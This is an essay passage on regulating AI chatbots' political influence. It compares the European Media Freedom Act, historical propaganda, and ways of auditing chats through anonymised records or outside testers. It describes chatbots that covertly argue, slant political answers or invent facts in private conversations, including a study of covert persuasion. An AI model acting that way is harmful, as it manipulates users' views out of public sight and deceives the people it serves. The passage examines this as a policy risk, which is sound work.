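The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires independent management and stable funding for public broadcasters, disclosure of news outlets' owners, and an assessment of how large media mergers would affect the range of opinion. It barely covers chatbots. An equivalent law for AI might stop a government from dictating a widely used model's political answers, keep public services from depending on a single supplier, and make it easy for people to switch providers.

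But rival sources haven't always been enough to counter propaganda. *The Birth of a Nation* was shown in a country with a free press, and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People campaigned against it from the start, yet violence rose when the film arrived. The Nazis became the largest party while Germany still had opposition newspapers. Rival sources help people who want to hear the other side, but many audiences for hate propaganda don't want to hear it.

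Persuasion by chatbot is also hard to rebut because the conversation is private, and nobody else knows what the chatbot told the user. Critics in a free country could watch *Jud Süß* and publish a reply, but a journalist can't review ten million chats, and a rival party can't answer a false claim it never hears. The chatbot, meanwhile, can answer every objection the user brings from a newspaper. A user may have access to a hundred news sites and still take most political questions to one trusted chatbot.

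Defenders of the rival-source approach can reply that users are free to leave, and that eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by only about one point. This is reassuring about occasional remarks from a general assistant, but less so about a companion that someone talks to for hours every day. No experiment has tested whether such a companion changes its user's political views.

Conversations with chatbots are easier to police than rumours or speeches because the company usually has a record of them. A law could give independent researchers access to samples of political conversations, with names removed, to check whether a model slants its answers or invents facts. Users would have good reason to object, since people tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, and a government with access to those records would know far more about its citizens' opinions than the SD did. Outside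 testers who pose as users avoid that danger, but they can't reproduce a user's months-long friendship with a chatbot.
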